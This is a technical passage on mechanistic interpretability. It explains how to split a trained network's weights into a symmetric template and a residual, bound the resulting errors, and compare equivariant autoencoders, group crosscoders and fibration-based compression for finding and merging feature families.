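Trained weights are never exactly equal. One way to handle this is to split them into a template, which has the symmetry exactly, and a residual, which holds everything else. Consider two snout units that feed two head units with these invented weights:

| | From the left-facing snout | From the right-facing snout |
|---|---|---|
| To the left-facing head | 1.0 | −0.6 |
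| To the right-facing head | −0.5 | 0.8 |

The symmetry pairs 1.0 with 0.8 and −0.6 with −0.5. Averaging each pair gives a template with a weight of 0.9 for the same direction and −0.55 for the opposite direction. The residual is what remains after subtracting the template:

| | From the left-facing snout | From the right-facing snout |
|---|---|---|
| To the left-facing head | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| To the right-facing head | 0.05 | −0.1 |

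The squared weights add up to 2.25 in the original table and 0.025 in the residual, so the residual holds about 1.1% of the squared weight. Averaging makes this share as small as possible because the mean of a set of numbers is the value with the smallest total squared distance from them. If there is a group, we can get the same template by transforming the whole weight matrix by each member, undoing the transformation on the output side, and averaging the results. Without a group, we average within each set of weights that should be equal under the proposed rule.

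If one unit is consistently stronger than its partner, the analyst should rescale it before averaging. Suppose the rows are (1, −0.5) and (−1, 2). Averaging them without rescaling leaves 10% of the squared weight in the residual, only because the second unit, with its inputs swapped, is twice as strong as the first. Halving the second unit's incoming weights and constant and doubling its outgoing weights makes the match exact. This doesn't affect the rest of the network, because halving a ReLU's input halves its output.

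A residual of 1.1% has to be compared with what chance would produce. If the four weights were independent random numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero, the share of squared weight left unexplained by the template would be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100%, so a residual of 1.1% or less would occur by chance in about 1.1% of cases. A residual this small is therefore good evidence for one pairing chosen in advance, but not for the best of a hundred candidates, since about one of them would fit this well by chance. Real connections are grids with many weights, which makes a close fit by chance rarer, but an analyst can also choose among many more pairings.

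For two families of ten, random weights would leave 90% in the residual on average, so a residual of 50% would be notable, though it would be unremarkable for families of two. The baseline also shifts if the weights share a sign. Weights that all lie between 0.8 and 1.2 leave a tiny residual however the features are paired. It is therefore safest to compare the result with the residual from the same weights after shuffling the partners.

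### The error after one layer

The residual also limits how far the template's activations can be from the network's. Write W for the weights, V for the template, R = W − V for the residual, and h for the incoming activations, and assume that the template keeps the network's constants. Before ReLU, the network and the template differ by Rh. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers: it leaves two positive numbers alone, sends two negative ones to the same value, and brings a positive and a negative number closer together. For each later unit m, the error is therefore at most

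Σ |R(n→m)| · h(n),

summed over the incoming units n. If the template also averages the constants, the difference between the two constants has to be added.

In the example, the absolute values in each row of the residual sum to 0.15, so the error is at most 0.75 if no incoming activation exceeds 5. For inputs of 5 and 1, the left-facing head unit receives 1.0·5 − 0.6·1 = 4.4 from the network and 0.9·5 − 0.55·1 = 3.95 from the template, an error of 0.45, or about 10% of the activation. An error of this order is typical, because a residual with 1.1% of the squared weight is about a tenth the size of the weights.

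The error can be proportionally larger when excitation and inhibition nearly cancel. For inputs of 5 and 8, the network gives the left-facing unit 5 − 4.8 = 0.2, while the template gives it 4.5 − 4.4 = 0.1. The absolute error is only 0.1, but that is half of the activation. This could matter if a later unit responds strongly to weak signals.

The bound can also provide a guarantee without running the network on any particular picture. If the template's two activations differ by more than twice the largest possible error, which is 1.5 in the example, the network must rank the two units in the same order as the template does. For inputs of 5 and 1, the template gives 3.95 and 0, so the guarantee applies. Such an argument is a compact proof if checking it takes less computation than trying every input. Symmetry can shorten these proofs further, because a result for the template's left-facing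 unit also holds for its right-facing one.

### How the error grows with depth

In the next layer, the template receives slightly wrong activations and multiplies them by slightly wrong weights. Let H be the largest activation in the network, r the largest row total of the residual and s the largest row total of the template, both in absolute value. If E is the largest error so far, the error after another layer is at most

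rH + sE.

The first term comes from the new layer's residual, and the second from the old error passing through the template. Because s is greater than 1 here (0.9 + 0.55 = 1.45), the old error can grow at every step. With activations of at most 5, the bound is 0.75 after one layer, 1.84 after two, 3.41 after three and 5.70 after four. The last bound exceeds the largest activation, so it is too loose to be useful. Units in a real network have hundreds of inputs, so their row totals are larger and the bound fails sooner.

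Actual errors are usually smaller than the bound because residuals with different signs cancel, but errors can accumulate steadily if the residuals all favour one side. The next table follows the example through four layers with the same weights and no constants. The left-facing picture supplies inputs of 5 and 1, and the right-facing one supplies 1 and 5. Each column gives the activation of the head unit that should respond.

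| Layer | Network, left-facing picture | Network, right-facing picture | Template, either picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.40 | 3.50 | 3.95 |
| 2 | 4.40 | 2.80 | 3.56 |
| 3 | 4.40 | 2.24 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 4.40 | 1.79 | 2.88 |

After four layers, the network responds about two and a half times as strongly to left-facing heads as to right-facing ones, while the template necessarily responds equally to both. An analyst who measured a residual of 1.1% in each layer and ignored it would miss this preference. Training might prevent such a drift by compensating in a later layer, but an analyst can't tell from a single layer's residual whether it has.

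### A procedure for using a match

An analyst can turn these calculations into a procedure with five steps.

1. Propose the match from the units' responses, and write down which weights it implies are equal. Weights that the analyst used to find the match can't serve as independent evidence for it.
2. Fit the template. For a flip, this includes mirroring the grids before averaging them, and for any match it includes correcting a fixed difference in strength.
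3. Measure the residual, both as a share of the squared weight and connection by connection, and compare it with the residual for shuffled partners.
4. Substitute the template for the network's own weights and run the network on new pictures. The matched units' activations should change little, and so should the final classifications.
5. Study the connections with the largest residuals and the pictures on which the substitution changes the activations most.

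The fourth step needs its own control. If replacing the weights with the template lowers accuracy by two points, one can add random changes of the same size to the original weights and see how much accuracy falls. A smaller drop from the random changes would mean that the residual contains something the network uses. Accuracy alone is a weak test because other units may compensate for an error in the matched ones, so the activations should be compared too.

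The procedure addresses two limitations that Olah and colleagues mention. Finding the families can take "quite a bit of work, poring through neurons". Once a family is found, one of its units may be wired differently or have "a small exception", so treating the family as equivariant leaves gaps in the analyst's understanding. Both limitations add time that the number of distinct weights doesn't reflect.

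Suppose a circuit takes ten hours to study from scratch and checking each further copy takes three. Two copies then take 13 hours instead of 20, and ten copies take 37 instead of 100. This cuts the time by factors of 1.5 and 2.7, well below the factors of two and ten expected from the weights alone, and the time spent finding the copies reduces the savings further. For large families, faster checking would save more time than a better template. For a pair, a match that takes more than ten hours to find and check saves no time.

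### Rare exceptions

A small average residual can hide a difference that matters in a few pictures. Suppose a human-head unit and a dog-head unit each have 500 incoming weights, 499 of which are 0.3 or −0.3 and match exactly between the units. The remaining weight comes from a collar detector and is 1.0 for the dog unit and 0 for the human unit. The template assigns 0.5 to both. The residual accounts for about 0.6% of the squared weight, half as much as in the snout example.

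When a collar in a picture activates the detector at 8, the template is still wrong by 4 for each unit before ReLU. It halves the collar's contribution to the dog unit and adds a contribution to the human unit that doesn't exist in the network. If one picture in 200 contains such a collar, the average error from this connection is only 0.02, so a test on randomly chosen photographs would show excellent agreement.

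Averaging matched units is especially likely to remove important differences when the match is between species. A collar should be treated the same way on a left-facing dog as on a right-facing one, so an exception in a mirrored pair is more likely to be noise or an irregularity of training. But a human unit and a dog unit are supposed to respond to different things, and the weights that make them do so may be few and large. Averaging removes these weights, so the template would describe what heads have in common and leave what distinguishes a dog's head from a person's in the residual.

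Several measurements can reveal such exceptions. Multiplying each residual by its input's highest activation shows how much that connection could matter at most. Sorting pictures by the change in activation, instead of averaging over them, would put the collars at the top. An analyst can also restore the largest residuals one at a time and count how many it takes to return the network's behaviour to normal. If five connections out of a thousand are enough, the template with its list of exceptions is still a short description, but if it takes four hundred, the analyst might as well have studied the two units separately.

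### Autoencoders with built-in rotations

Equivariance might also reduce the number of features to analyze in a sparse autoencoder, since an ordinary one may learn a separate feature for every orientation of the same object. Erdogan and Lucic designed an equivariant version to avoid this. It learns to produce the same features for a picture and its rotated copies, and to reconstruct the activations for one standard orientation. A separate matrix M then converts this reconstruction to the picture's actual orientation. M is applied once for a quarter-turn and twice for a half-turn. A second matrix handles flips.

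The groups are ordinary groups of image transformations, either the four quarter-turns or the eight combinations of quarter-turns and flips. All the transformations in a group share one set of features, so the number of adjustable weights doesn't grow with the size of the group. However, the matrix needs an entry for every pair of activations.

How much the matrix contributes depends on the network. For pictures of simple shapes, the fitted matrices explained at least 97% of the variance in both a transformer and a convolutional network. The assumption that rotation changes nothing accounted for about 95% in the transformer but only 18–20% in the convolutional network. The matrices raised the figure from 91–92% to 94–95% for a network trained on galaxy images, and from 78–81% to 88–89% for one trained on blood cells. In the blood-cell network, more than a tenth of the variance remains unexplained,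 and no choice of features on top of the same matrix would recover it.

Erdogan and Lucic tested whether the features were useful by training small classifiers to answer 180 yes-or-no questions about the pictures of shapes. The table gives the classifiers' average F1 scores. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases that a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. The scores are for the larger group, with the autoencoders limited to eight active features and the classifiers using up to eight selected features.

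| Question | Best other autoencoder | Best equivariant autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Is a given shape present? | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Is it in a given position? | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Is it in a given orientation? | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Is it in a given position and orientation? | 0.37 | 0.58 |

The advantage is largest where orientation matters. Part of it may come from the matrices, because applying the right power of M requires knowing how far the picture was turned, and the other autoencoders had to infer this from the activations. But when the classifiers could use 16 features, an ordinary autoencoder with four times as many features did better on the question about position, at 0.64 against 0.60.

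The equivariant autoencoders often reconstructed the activations less accurately, although their features were more useful. This happened in artificial data with known features, in the transformer, and for galaxies and blood cells. Erdogan and Lucic suggest that ordinary autoencoders improve their reconstructions by using features that don't correspond to any real ones. A description can leave a larger residual and still be closer to the features the network uses, so residual size can't be the only criterion for choosing between two templates.

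None of this shortens a circuit yet. The experiments cover only features within one layer, and how such features interact across layers remains future work. The saving so far is in the number of features an analyst has to interpret, which falls by a factor of up to four or eight.

### Finding the families automatically

Gorton's group crosscoder helps find feature families. It takes the activations at one point of an untransformed image and predicts the activations at the corresponding point in all 32 rotated and mirrored versions. Each feature is therefore a list of 32 blocks, one per version. Rotating a feature moves its blocks along the list, so software can test whether two features are copies of each other without rerunning the network.

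The blocks also show how many distinct copies to expect. A line detector repeats after a half-turn, so 16 rotations give it only eight distinct orientations, while a curve detector has 16. An analyst needs these counts to work out which weights should be equal.

The group crosscoder needs 32 blocks for every feature, and would need twice as many for a group twice as large, whereas the equivariant autoencoder keeps one version of each feature and a matrix. In tests on artificial data, Erdogan and Lucic found that their method recovered the known features better than a group crosscoder while using fewer adjustable weights. However, the crosscoder makes no assumption about how activations change, so it could represent a transformation that no single matrix describes.

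Gorton reports clusters of features and their symmetries but doesn't fit a template to the weights between them or measure how much shorter a circuit becomes. Gorton suggests extending the method to changes of scale and hue, which act on images as rotations do. Extending it to species would be difficult because a picture of a person doesn't determine which dog should replace the person.

### Merging units without a group

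The most direct attempts at compression use graph fibrations. They treat a network as a graph, with units as nodes and weights on the connections. A fibration sorts the nodes into classes so that any two nodes in a class receive the same total weight from every class. One can then replace each class with a single node. *Quasifibrations of Graphs to Find Symmetries in Biological Networks* (2021) shows that this doesn't require a group by merging some nodes of a rigid graph, in which no rearrangement of the nodes except the identity preserves the connections.

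Velarde, Parra and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Fibration Symmetries in Geometric Deep Learning*, applied the idea to neural networks by merging units whose activities match to within a threshold. No group has to relate the units.

In an exact fibration, a single weight that is slightly off can prevent a merger. In *M-Fibration Theory with Applications to Weighted Graphs*, Boldi, Velarde and Makse (2026) therefore allow a tolerance ε. Each class has a centre, such as the average of its members' incoming weights, and every member's incoming weights must lie within ε of it. The merged unit takes the centre as its incoming weights and the sum of its members' outgoing weights as its outgoing weights. This is the template method with the further step of discarding the separate units. They applied their method to three trained networks, scaling distances so that one tolerance could serve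 all layers.

| Network | Tolerance | Units left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 0 | 400 | 97.76% |
| | 0.4 | 305 | 97.53% |
| | 0.5 | 169 | 79.6% |
| Digits, convolutional | 0 | 176 | 99.09% |
| | 0.4 | 166 | 98.89% |
| | 0.5 | 18 | 14.7% |
| Small photographs, convolutional | 0 | 5,248 | 94.16% |
| | 0.35 | 3,233 | 90.18% |
| | 0.40 | 2,493 | 10.0% |

All three networks tolerate some merging and then fail suddenly. The third still worked at a tolerance of 0.35, with 44% of its weights, but at 0.40, with 28%, its accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing among its ten categories. Boldi and colleagues attribute the abrupt drop to their criterion, which lets every unit use up the full tolerance, and report that accuracy falls gradually with methods that form tighter groups. Whatever the cause, good accuracy with a small residual doesn't show that a slightly larger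 one would be harmless.

Tolerance also makes the grouping ambiguous. With exact equality, there is always a single coarsest way to merge the units, and a simple algorithm finds it, but with a tolerance there may not be one. Suppose three units have incoming weights of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 and the tolerance is 0.1. The second can join the first or the third, but no single value is within 0.1 of all three. Boldi and colleagues construct such a case and conjecture that finding the smallest number of classes is computationally hard in general. Approximate feature families have the same problem. When features differ by small steps, the boundaries between families may depend on the order in which the analyst compares the features.

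These savings differ from those a matched pair offers. Boldi and colleagues keep the input units separate, so two first-layer units can merge exactly only if they have the same weight from every input. Two units in the next layer can merge only if they receive the same total from each class of identical units, and so on upwards. Exact fibrations of this kind therefore find units that respond identically to the same picture, whereas a left-facing and a right-facing head unit respond alike to different pictures. Merging those two would destroy the distinction between left and right. The template method keeps both units and shares only the description of their weights.

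We therefore learn little about human and dog units from fibration compression. If a tolerant method merged them, the network could no longer distinguish people from dogs at that layer, so the merger would count as an error. The next table shows what each attempt achieved.

| Attempt | Structure | What became smaller | Category swap compressed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdogan and Lucic | Groups of four and eight transformations of images | The number of features to interpret | No |
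| Gorton | Group of 32 rotations and mirrorings | The work of finding families | No |
| Velarde and colleagues | Fibrations, no group needed | The number of units | No |
| Boldi and colleagues | Approximate fibrations, no group needed | The number of units and weights | No |

The two attempts that use groups handle transformed copies but don't extend to circuits. The other two shrink whole networks by merging duplicates. For the human and dog units, an analyst would have to fit a template by hand across the few layers where both have counterparts. Under the hours assumed above, a successful match would reduce 20 hours of work to 13, plus the time spent finding the match. Most of the three hours of checking would go into the connections that distinguish the two species.
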